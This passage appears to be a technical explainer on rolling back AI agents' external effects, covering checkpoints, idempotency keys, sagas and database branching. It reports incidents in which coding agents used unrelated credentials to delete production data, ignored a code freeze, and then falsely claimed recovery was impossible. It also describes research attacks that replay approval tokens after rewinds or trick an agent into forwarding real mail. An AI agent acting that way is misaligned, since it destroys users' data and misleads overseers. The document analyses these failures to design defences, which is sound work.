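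A patent, *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, gives an example with two programs and a printer. Each program saves its incoming messages to disk so that it can replay them after a crash, but it doesn't wait for the save before continuing. The events are as follows:

1. The first program starts work on its sixth message and, as a result, sends a message to the second program.
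2. The second program saves that message and sends a line of text to the printer.
3. The first program still hasn't saved its sixth message.

If the first program crashed now, it would lose the sixth message. If the line had already been printed, the recovered system would have no record of the event that led to it, and the printing couldn't be undone. The system therefore waits before sending the line to the printer. It keeps a list of the inputs that each outgoing message depends on, compares the list with what each program has saved, and releases the message once all those inputs are on disk.

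Waiting causes delays, so the patent allows an exception for recipients that can undo their work. The system may send an unconfirmed message to a suitable database, which does the work but makes it permanent only after receiving a final signal.

Outgoing messages have to wait longer if a user may undo the agent's work than if the system only has to recover from a crash. After a crash, the system tries to return to the state that sent the message, so it can safely send the message once it has saved what it needs to rebuild that state. A user who rejects an agent's work wants to discard that state, so the message is safe to send only after the user has decided to keep the work behind it. The message therefore has to wait for a person to review the session, which takes longer than writing data to disk.

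An email can be held for later delivery, but holding messages doesn't work when a program needs the reply to continue, as Sun and colleagues conceded about their own proposal in 2005. An agent that asks a payment service for a price can't finish its task while the request sits in a queue. The developer can provide a substitute service that gives realistic answers, or someone can approve the request before it goes out.

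In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe agents' inability to undo external actions as a form of the output commit problem. They note that Google's documentation for its Agent Development Kit warns that rewinding a session can't undo external side effects. Rewinding can even lead an agent to repeat them.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live data of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car-rental businesses manage bookings and payments. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to April 24. The company's founder, Crane, published a long account on X the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, blaming both Cursor, whose agent PocketOS was using, and Railway, the company's cloud provider.

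According to Crane, the agent was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and working on a routine task in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing. It decided to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a volume, a disk that PocketOS rented from Railway. It needed an access token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage its web domains, but the token also gave permission to delete volumes.

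The agent sent one request to delete the volume that held the production database, and Railway's server carried it out in nine seconds without requiring confirmation. Crane says Railway stored the volume's backups in the same place, so they were lost too.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Landymore cautions in *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database* that Crane's account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis, which may be wrong. The agent also said it had broken its rules and quoted a rule against destructive git commands. But it had deleted the volume with `curl`, a program that sends web requests, so an agent could have obeyed the wording of that rule and still sent the same command. Crane concludes that written instructions are only advice to a model, and that the services it uses have to enforce the limits.

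### Would a sandbox have saved the database?

Suppose the agent had worked in a microVM with a private clone of the project and a checkpoint after every command, but with the same token and network access. Its command would still have read the token and sent the request, and Railway would still have deleted the volume. A rollback would not have restored the volume, because all the damage would have been outside the recovery boundary.

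The other safeguards would have missed the deletion too. `git diff` would have shown nothing, because no project file had changed. A sandbox that accepts commands based on their exit codes would have accepted this one, since `curl` normally returns zero once it has received a reply. Abdelwahab explains in Railway's own statement, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the server handled the request exactly like one from an automated deployment.

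A sandbox could have helped only by withholding something the agent needed for the deletion. If the token was outside the project directory, a sandbox containing only the project would have kept the agent from finding it. But a complete copy of the project would have included the token if it was stored there, and Crane doesn't say where the file was.

Blocking Railway's address would also have prevented the deletion, but an agent working on a staging environment hosted by Railway may need that address. Railway's programming interface (API) receives harmless and destructive requests at the same address, so a proxy would have had to read each request to tell them apart.

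A narrower token seems the most practical fix, but Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have had one. Crane writes that every Railway token had full access and that customers had been asking for limited ones for years. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and says a project token can be restricted to a single environment. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process didn't make the right choice obvious.

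If Abdelwahab is right, Railway should have refused a request that used a staging token to delete a production volume. Even so, the project tokens Abdelwahab describes are restricted to an environment but not to particular types of action, and PocketOS needed a token that could only change domains.

Railway now recommends that agents connect through its MCP server, which offers a fixed set of tools and uses short-lived tokens that aren't stored on the user's disk. That setup removes the kind of forgotten token that caused this deletion. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong thing, so Abdelwahab's claim that the setup makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

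### Did PocketOS get its data back?

It probably did, although published accounts conflict. On Saturday, April 25, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still couldn't say whether recovery was possible. By then PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup and was missing the bookings made since.

On April 27, Crane posted that Railway's chief executive had sent word that the data was recovered. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes that post and describes the recovery as "apparently in full". Abdelwahab's undated statement, which Railway had published by May 1, says that the customer is back up with all their data.

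Two undated news articles disagree about whether the data was fully recovered. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that Railway recovered it after two days. Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from the past few months. Techzine's version matches what Crane wrote on the Saturday and doesn't mention the later recovery, so it probably describes the earlier situation. The claim that every record came back rests on Railway's word and a short post by Crane.

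Abdelwahab also disputes that the backups were gone, saying the agent's request had only made them look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in addition to the backups that customers set up. Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy Railway used for the recovery.

Customers could not have counted on such a recovery. Another customer lost a volume on April 13 and asked for help on Railway's forum. A Railway employee replied in the thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated May 1, announced that the 48-hour period now also covers deletions through the API.

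Even a complete recovery of the database would not have undone everything. On the Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment company Stripe also kept billing some newer customers who were missing from the old backup. Crane expected the cleanup to take weeks.

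### The database column and the email

In the phone-number task, only the dropped database column (effect 4) and the sent email (effect 6) remain after the developer deletes the sandbox.

The loss of the database column resembles the PocketOS deletion on a smaller scale. The agent got the database's address and password from `.env`, so the server treated its command as an authorized user's. The developer could have prevented the loss by giving the sandbox a different `.env`, with the address of a private test database. The backup needed to restore the column should be stored where the password in `.env` doesn't give access.

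For the email, the developer could have used the service's test mode, if it has one, or a local substitute that accepts outgoing mail without delivering it. The agent would still have received its confirmation, and the developer could have read the message before anyone else did. Once the real service has delivered the email, rolling back the service would remove its record of sending the message, but the recipient would still have it.

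## Can a rollback itself do harm?

A rollback can do harm by erasing the agent's record of an action whose effect remains. In the earlier notation, the result is (s, w'). If s includes the agent's conversation or its list of finished steps, the agent is back at the point before the action and will probably repeat it, which is harmless for a file edit but costs money for a payment.

The agent can also lose track of something it has done. *Safe to Resume?*, by Wu and colleagues, describes an agent that asks a cloud service for a new credential and crashes before noting its identifier. After the rollback, the agent asks for another. The first credential still works, but nobody knows to revoke it.

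### Paying $500 twice

Zheng and colleagues describe how a rollback can lead to a double payment:

1. A user asks the agent to send $500 to Bob. The harness has saved a checkpoint before the transfer.
2. The agent makes up a unique reference number, and the bank transfers the money.
3. The agent asks a service that Bob controls to confirm the receipt. The service sends back a malformed reply, and the agent crashes.
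4. The harness automatically restores the checkpoint.
5. The agent makes up a different reference number and requests the transfer again. The bank has never seen this number, so it pays.

Bob now has $1,000. Each further crash and restore would bring him another $500, and every transfer would look legitimate in the bank's records. An ordinary network failure after step 2 could also cause a double payment, even if Bob were honest.

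### Why the reference number didn't help

Reference numbers are supposed to make retries safe. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) describes Stripe's version, called an idempotency key. If a program sends the same key and details twice, Stripe returns the original charge instead of making a new one. If the key is the same but the details have changed, Stripe rejects the request.

This works only if the retry uses the original key. In the example, the agent created the key after the checkpoint, so the rollback erased it. An ordinary program that picked a random number at that point would have the same problem, but its programmer can save the number first and have the program read it back. A model, however, writes the request from scratch each time. Zheng and colleagues note that its output can vary even at the setting meant to make it repeatable, because of rounding differences in the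 graphics processor.

Software outside the model can compute the key instead. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) derives it from the agent's identity, the type of action, the contents of the request and the approximate time. But if the restored agent rewords the payment note, the contents change and so does the key.

*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) uses only selected fields to identify repeated calls and, by default, returns the saved result for any repeat within 24 hours. If those fields were the recipient and the amount, a payment with a reworded note would still count as a repeat. However, if a user really wanted to pay Bob $500 twice in one day, only one payment would go through.

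### How often do agents repeat themselves?

Zheng and colleagues tested the double payment in Claude Code with Alibaba's Qwen3-32B model and a simulated bank that recognised repeated reference numbers. All 10 runs with a restore produced a duplicate payment, and none of the 10 runs without a restore did, so the restore caused the duplicates. But the researchers had placed the checkpoint just before the payment, and 10 runs with one model can't show how often this happens in normal use.

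They also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and products, and found at least 45 reports of problems with tool calls and their effects. None of the 12 guaranteed that a call would take effect exactly once. Users of the agent framework CrewAI reported repeated emails, and users of the automation tool n8n reported repeated charges. In Cursor, undoing one agent's work also reverted the work of others. Not all of the reports involve rollbacks or duplicates.

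In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested five frameworks with scripted programs and kept a separate log of every effect. After a crash, LangGraph reran a completed step even though it had saved the result. CrewAI also reran completed work, contrary to its documentation. CrewAI's own counter ended at the correct value because it had restarted from its initial value, so only Khan's log revealed the repeat. If that step had charged a card, the customer would have paid twice while the program's records looked right. Another framework, pydantic-graph, avoided duplicates only because it couldn't resume after a crash mid-step.

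### Five ways a restored agent can go wrong

Wu and colleagues ran 347 tasks in each of five systems: LangGraph, CrewAI, Cline, E2B and the general-purpose agent Hermes. They then restored a randomly chosen checkpoint from each of the 1,735 runs and looked for five types of failure.

| Failure | Example | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint leaves out something the agent relies on | The agent remembers checking a settings file, but the system has rebuilt the file from an unchecked original | 67.2% |
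| Parts of the checkpoint come from different moments | The conversation says the tests passed, but the files are from before the fix | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed | A restored mailing list includes someone who has since left the company | 11.4% |
| The agent gets a different result the second time | A random selection of tests found a bug, but the next selection misses it | 67.7% |
| The agent has lost its record of an external effect | The agent pays an invoice again | 2.3% |

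The researchers counted a difference if it could make the task fail or change its outcome. A changed outcome could be a different solution that also works, so the two largest figures don't mean that two-thirds of rollbacks do damage. The 2.3% is probably too low for agents that send messages or make payments, because most of the test tasks involved only local files, databases or simulated environments.

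Saving more of the computer's state prevented some of the failures. E2B, which saves files and memory together, had no failures of the first two types. It still had 55 runs in which the outside world no longer matched the checkpoint and 175 in which the agent got a different result.

If a rollback restores the agent but not an outside service, repeating an identical request can be dangerous. In an attack the researchers built against Cline, the agent applies an email forwarding rule to a test mailbox. It then selects a real mailbox for a harmless check, and a malicious tool causes an error during that check. The user restores the agent's task history to the point before it created the rule, but the mail service still has the real mailbox selected. When the agent repeats its request, the service starts forwarding email from the real mailbox.

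### Approvals that come back

Some systems approve a dangerous action by giving the agent a single-use token. If the user rolls the agent back to a checkpoint from just before it used the token, the agent has the token again and no memory of using it. Zheng and colleagues warn that a dishonest employee could get approval to delete one customer's data, rewind the agent and use the same approval to delete another's.

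In their tests, a server that checked only whether the token was genuine accepted it again in both attempts, while a server that kept a list of used tokens rejected every attempt. The list has to be kept outside whatever the rollback restores. The researchers cite a bug report about Vault, a program for storing secrets, in which restoring Vault's database from a snapshot brought back a single-use token.

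One approval can also let an action run several times if several processes resume the same paused run at once. When Khan had 16 processes do this in LangGraph, the approved action ran 16 times in each of ten trials, because each process checked that the approval was unused before any other had recorded using it. Khan fixed this by making each process claim the approval in a shared database before acting, so only one could succeed. The fix is optional because LangGraph reads the database the same way whether it is resuming a run or inspecting it, so a user could accidentally use up an approval by inspecting a paused run.

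Users may also go back to an approval because they have changed their minds. Khan approved an action, then returned to the same checkpoint and rejected the action. LangGraph saved the rejection but acted on the earlier approval. In tests with two Claude models, LangGraph reused the old decision in all 80 runs.

A second "yes" to a request for approval might be an accidental copy of the first message, which the software should ignore, or a request to try the approved action again on a new branch. Khan proves that no software can handle both cases correctly if nothing in the message distinguishes them. The user's message therefore needs to show whether it is a duplicate or a request for a new branch.

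### Keeping a record outside the checkpoint

Zheng and colleagues propose a system called ACRFence, which would log every irreversible tool call in a place that the rollback doesn't affect. After a restore, a second model would compare each new call with the log:

- **Same intent.** If only details such as the reference number have changed, ACRFence returns the recorded reply without making the call.
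- **Different intent.** If the recipient has changed, for example, it blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch.
- **Used credential.** If the agent is about to reuse a single-use token, it warns the agent first.

In the $500 example, Bob would be paid once, and the restored agent would receive the bank's original confirmation. But the March 2026 paper contains no implementation or test of ACRFence. The researchers acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call or be manipulated by an attacker.

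Returning recorded replies works for ordinary programs. DBOS, a library that saves each step's result and reuses it after a crash, passed all of Khan's tests, though it took 2.9 to 5 times as long as LangGraph's usual method to act on an approval. Khan tested DBOS with a scripted program that makes the same calls each time, so the results don't show how well this approach works for an agent that rewrites its requests.

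A recorded reply can also be out of date. *Replay Is a Family of Assertions* (2026) requires software to return the recorded reply when a one-time action has already taken effect, but assumes the outside world still matches the record. If the developer has since refunded the $500, the old confirmation will mislead the agent.

A crash can also happen between an action and the checkpoint that records it. Wu and colleagues tested this in 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources. When the workflow acted first, 90 of the 96 recoveries failed because the agent could repeat something it had already done. When it saved first, 93 failed because the checkpoint recorded an action that had never happened.

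### Asking the service what happened

To close that gap, the system can record each action before attempting it, send the request with a fixed key and, after a crash, check with the service whether the action took effect. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested a system that does all three. It repeated none of 200 actions after crashes or duplicate requests, whereas simpler systems repeated 117. Without the check with the service, the system still repeated no actions, but in all 100 crashes that came just after an action, it couldn't determine whether the action had happened.

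This protection made the system about seven times slower than one without safeguards. Xu also recorded the models' requests and reused them, so the tests leave out the changes in wording that make ordinary keys fail.

Checking with the service isn't enough without a key, because a delayed request may take effect after the check. Suppose the agent asks the bank whether a transfer went through, and the bank has no record of it. If the request was lost, the agent has to send it again, but if it is still on its way, sending it again pays Bob twice. Li proves that no method based only on checking can avoid this problem unless the delay has a known limit.

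Li also measured the problem in 25,930 runs with simulated services. When a service had acted but its reply was lost, the strongest models usually checked first and repeated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the request was still on its way, they repeated it in 56%. In 90% of the runs with a duplicated action, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

Duplicates fell from 28% to 4% across the models tested when agents could attach a key to every request that changes something. All the remaining duplicates came from agents that left out the key at first or changed it when they retried. Li's agents hadn't been rolled back, so they could still look up the key they had used. A restored agent may not be able to, so the harness should create the key and store it outside the checkpoint. With services that don't accept keys, the harness can only check, wait or ask a person.

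### Sending the email twice

Suppose the developer with the phone-number task rewinds the agent to a point before it submitted the test form. If the rewind includes the conversation, the agent has no record of the email (effect 6) and may submit the form again, sending a second email. It may also try to drop the database column again (effect 4). That command will fail because the column is already gone. The failure does no further damage, but the agent may look for a bug that doesn't exist.

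The developer could rewind only the files, as Claude Code allows. The agent's conversation history would then still include the email it sent, but it would also include passing test results for code that no longer exists. Whichever they choose, the developer should tell the agent what the rollback restored, which effects remain and which tests it needs to run again.

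## Can databases and remote services be given an undo?

Restoring a sandbox doesn't bring back a column that the agent has dropped from a database on another server. Either that server has to keep data to restore from, or other software has to act before the change takes effect, as Planarian does by saving the old contents of rows before the agent changes them. Giving the agent its own copy of the database is often easier.

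### A branch of a database

Copying a large database in full is slow and takes a lot of storage. Neon, which hosts PostgreSQL databases, offers branches instead. Neon's *Branching* describes a branch as a copy-on-write clone, which starts with its parent's data and then changes independently. According to Neon's *Which Postgres platforms support branching a database like Git?*, creating a branch takes seconds whatever the size of the database, and the branch stores only the pages (blocks of data) that it changes.

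PostgreSQL records every change in a log before updating its data files, so it can recover after a crash. Neon keeps this log on separate servers and rebuilds the data from it. Databricks runs the same database, according to Neon's *Top level overview*, and explains that these servers can reconstruct a page as it was at any position in the log.

Suppose a live database's log has reached position 1,000 when the developer creates a branch. The branch shares the log up to that point and then adds its own entries. If the agent drops the phone-number column on the branch, that change becomes entry 1,001 in the branch's log. A customer who places an order at the same moment creates a different entry 1,001 in the live database's log. Neon reads a page on the branch by replaying the shared entries and then the branch's own, so the order doesn't appear there. The column stays in the live database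 because the drop is recorded only in the branch's log.

These commands, adapted from Neon's *Schema diff tutorial*, create a branch, drop the column there and compare the result with the live database:

```
neon branches create --name drop-phone --parent production
neon connection-string drop-phone --database-name app --psql
app=> ALTER TABLE contacts DROP COLUMN phone;
app=> \q
neon branches schema-diff production drop-phone --database app
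```

The last command would show a minus sign in front of the line that defines `phone`. But according to Neon's *Schema diff*, the command compares only schemas, the definitions of tables and columns. If the agent had also emptied the table, the comparison wouldn't show it.

The developer can reject the change by deleting the branch, or try again by using Neon's *Reset from parent* feature, which replaces everything on the branch with the parent's latest schema and data.

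Accepting the change takes more work because Neon can't merge branches. In Databricks' *Dev workflow tutorial*, developers apply the same schema change to the parent and then deploy the new code. The agent should therefore save its change as a migration script, which the developer can review and run again. Changes to the data are harder to carry over because customers may have edited the same rows in the meantime.

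Dolt, a database modeled on git, can merge branches. According to *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026), it stores data in a tree and identifies each piece by a hash, a code computed from its contents. A branch is a pointer to the top of a tree. Dolt can quickly find the differences between two branches by comparing hashes, because pieces with the same hash are identical.

Ang and colleagues compared Neon, Dolt and four other options on workloads in which agents create many branches. Neon took 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch and 1,500 times as long to switch to one, mostly because it starts a new server process for each branch. But Dolt's reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. No option completed all five workloads within two hours. *Git4Data* (2026), a paper on a newer system, reports that branching overhead stayed low with 1,000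 agents at once, though the agents then competed for processors and disks. These differences matter for large searches, but a developer who needs one branch an hour can wait a few seconds.

If the database is on the developer's own machine, PostgreSQL 18 can clone it on a filesystem that supports reflinks. According to Ang and colleagues, everyone has to disconnect from the original while it is being copied. The clone is on the same server as the original, so the agent needs a database account that can open only the clone.

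With any of these systems, the agent should receive the branch's address and password but no credentials that work on the original. A branch would not have saved PocketOS, because its agent found a token that could delete the live volume.

### Separating development from production

In July 2025 a Replit agent deleted a live database that it had been using for development. Replit builds and hosts apps from users' descriptions, and the agent was working on an app belonging to SaaStr, a community for software businesses. According to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, the database held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. SaaStr had declared a code freeze and told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to make changes, but the agent ran destructive commands after its queries came back empty.

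The agent then wrongly claimed that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. SaaStr recovered its data, though it's unclear from the company's account whether every record came back.

Replit apps at the time used one database for both testing and live customers, which SaaStr hadn't realized. Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that each app would get two databases and that the agent would work only on the development one. Replit also added a planning mode that changes nothing, gave the agent access to the rollback documentation, and expanded its checkpoints to cover the database as well as the code and conversation. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that Replit introduced the split for new apps first.

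Replit used Neon's branches for the database part of a checkpoint. When a user previewed a checkpoint from, say, three days earlier, Neon created a branch from that moment in the database's history, and Replit loaded the code saved at the same time. The user could try the old version without changing the current data. Replit has since moved its development databases to its own servers.

Blocking the agent from changing the production database is safer than telling it not to, because the agent can disobey an instruction. Replit's *Development and production databases* says that the agent can now read a copy of the production database but can't change the original. But the agent's schema changes still reach production when the user publishes the app, so if the agent drops a column in development, publishing drops it in production too.

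Replit therefore flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a copy of production with the changes applied, and changes production itself only after the user approves. Renaming a column can still lose data. If the agent renames `phone` to `phone_number`, it looks as if one column was deleted and another added. Replit asks the user whether this is a rename, and if the user doesn't confirm that it is, the phone numbers are lost.

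By default, Replit's rollback restores the code but not the development database, and it never restores the production database automatically. According to Replit's *Production Databases*, restoring production is a separate operation that doesn't change the app, so the user has to roll back the code and restore the database to keep them consistent.

The split also took a long time to reach every app. Replit's documentation still includes instructions for checking whether an older app shares one database between development and production. The split covers only databases that Replit manages, so the agent may be able to change a database elsewhere if the user has given the app its password.

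### Holding an action until later

Changes to a database can be undone by keeping a copy, but a sent email can't, so software has to hold the email until the work it depends on is finished. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this, using the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a rental car and then emails a confirmation.

Atomix runs between the agent and its tools. It makes the reservations immediately because the agent needs the real replies, but it holds the email and reports it to the agent as queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the email. If everything succeeds, it sends the email. When several agents work on the same booking, Atomix also waits for earlier work on it to finish, and it cancels an agent's actions if the data they relied on has changed.

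*Cordon* (2026) describes a stricter design that holds every external effect until the whole task is complete and has passed a check. This avoids having to cancel reservations, but it doesn't suit tasks in which the agent needs replies from remote services to continue.

Some payment systems let a business, such as a hotel, reserve an amount on a customer's card and then collect it days later or release it. Few services offer this for other actions. If Atomix holds two emails and the second fails after the first has gone out, it can only report what happened, because ordinary mail servers can't guarantee that they will accept either both emails or neither.

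Someone also has to decide when to release the action. Atomix releases it when the software's conditions are met, without checking whether the email should be sent at all. A developer can add a check at that point, such as a request for approval. The system must then ensure that one approval releases the action only once, which LangGraph failed to do in Khan's tests.

### Grace periods for deletions

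A service can also hide deleted data and keep it for a while before erasing it, while giving the agent a normal reply. Replit, for example, keeps a removed production database for seven days, during which the user can ask its support staff to restore it.

This applies to removing a whole database, not to deleting rows or columns inside it. To undo those deletions, Neon keeps a history of changes. According to its 2025 documentation, the history covers one day by default and up to 30 days on the most expensive plan. A longer history costs more because Neon stores more of the log.

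If the agent drops the phone number column from the live database at noon and the developer notices at three, restoring the database to 11:59 would also erase three hours of orders. With Neon, the developer can instead create a branch of the database as it was at 11:59 and leave the live one running. The developer can then add the column back to the live database and copy the phone numbers from the branch.

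A grace period helps only if it covers deletions made through the service's API and someone notices the deletion before the period ends. Railway's grace period originally didn't cover API deletions.

### Why a refund doesn't restore the past

When an action has already taken effect, a second action may offset it. Garcia-Molina and Salem developed this idea in their 1987 paper *Sagas* for database operations so long that they would block everyone else. They split the operation into steps (T1, T2, T3 and so on) and gave each step a compensating action (C1, C2, C3 and so on). If T3 fails, the system runs C2 and then C1. In the meantime, other users can see the results of T1 and T2 and may act on them.

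Suppose an agent testing a checkout page accidentally charges a customer $100, and the shop refunds the money two days later. The customer had $120 in the bank, so the charge leaves $20. The next day, a $50 phone bill payment fails and the bank charges a $15 fee. After the refund, the customer has $105 and still owes $50. Without the mistaken charge, they would have paid the bill and had $70 left, so they are $15 worse off. The shop may also have lost a processing fee.

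The refund canceled the charge but not its consequences. In the notation used earlier, the refund brought w' closer to w, but the two still differ.

A compensating action can also fail. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that it is a separate operation, which needs its own permissions and may have its own dependencies. A refund, for example, may fail because the customer has closed the account or because the agent's token allows charges but not refunds. An agent that crashes partway through may also issue the refund twice, unless a log outside its checkpoint (such as the one proposed in ACRFence) records the first refund.

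### Compensation for agents

*GoEX* (2024), by Patil, Zhang and colleagues, was an early proposal to give language models an undo. They suggested that people could check the result of an action instead of the code that would perform it, provided the system could undo the action or at least limit the damage. In 2025, Chang and Geng applied the saga idea to groups of agents in *SagaLLM*. Each step comes with a compensating action, which the system runs if a later step fails. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over long periods, calls this approach the most principled response to external effects, but only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any kind of rollback.

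More recent papers borrow the database term "transaction", meaning a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) treats an agent's whole task as one transaction. If the task fails, the system must reverse its effects or compensate for them, so that no invalid effects remain. The refund example shows why this is sometimes impossible.

In each of 500 trials, Mohammadi and colleagues had something happen that should have stopped an email, such as a failed tool or a timeout. They measured how often different methods let the email go out anyway.

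| Method | Emails sent by mistake, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation, as in a saga | 400 |
| Atomix, with the email tool given the wrong label | 300 |
| Returning to a checkpoint and trying again | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |

Compensation did badly because nothing can unsend an email. Every method delivered all 500 emails in a matching set that should have been sent, so Atomix didn't get its score by blocking everything. Like Atomix, two other methods sent no emails by mistake, but they needed more code for each tool.

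A developer has to tell Atomix whether each tool's effects can be reversed. If the developer labels the email tool wrongly, Atomix doesn't hold the email, as the third row shows. It also can't hold anything the agent sends by another route, such as a shell command.

The advantage was smaller when the task was only to recover from errors. The researchers gave an agent 30 customer-service tasks for a simulated shop and made 30% of its tool calls go wrong. With Atomix, the agent completed 57% of the tasks without leaving duplicates or unfinished changes. It completed between 0 and 7% with compensation alone and with five other methods. But it completed 53% by returning to a checkpoint and trying again, and the difference from Atomix was not statistically significant. The researchers wrote simplified versions of the competing methods themselves, so commercial products might do better.

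### The trouble with test copies

A Neon branch contains all of the parent's data by default, including customers' names and addresses. If the agent prints some of these rows, they reach the model's provider. The copied email addresses are real, so an application that runs on the branch with a working password for the mail service could email actual customers.

Neon can create a branch with the schema and no data, which avoids both problems. But some mistakes show up only with real data. If the agent changes a column of ages from text to numbers, the change might work on ten invented customers but fail in production, where somebody once typed "n/a". Replit says this kind of change needs care, as does requiring unique values in a table that already has duplicates. Developers can compromise by copying the real data and replacing the personal details, as long as they keep oddities like the "n/a".

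Test copies can differ from production in other ways too. Replit's two databases run on different infrastructure, and publishing doesn't transfer triggers, which are actions a database performs automatically when data changes. An app that relies on a trigger could pass every test in development and then fail in production.

Some remote services have no test mode. The developer can write a substitute, but it will behave as the developer expects the service to, so it may miss important errors. A separate account with a low spending limit is more realistic. Actions there are still real, but they cost less and affect only the developer.

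### The column and the email again

If the agent had worked on a branch, the live database would have kept every phone number, and the developer could have undone the dropped column (effect 4) by deleting the branch.

If the developer likes the change and runs the migration on the live database, the phone numbers are at risk again. Neon's *AI database versioning* recommends taking a snapshot before any schema change and at the start of each agent session. The developer can also publish the new code first and drop the column a few weeks later, once it is clear that nobody needs the numbers.

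The email (effect 6) is harder to catch than the one in the travel example because the agent used a form rather than an email tool. A system that holds only emails would have let it through, so the developer would have had to hold the form submission. Now that the email has arrived, the only option left is to compensate with a second email that explains the first.
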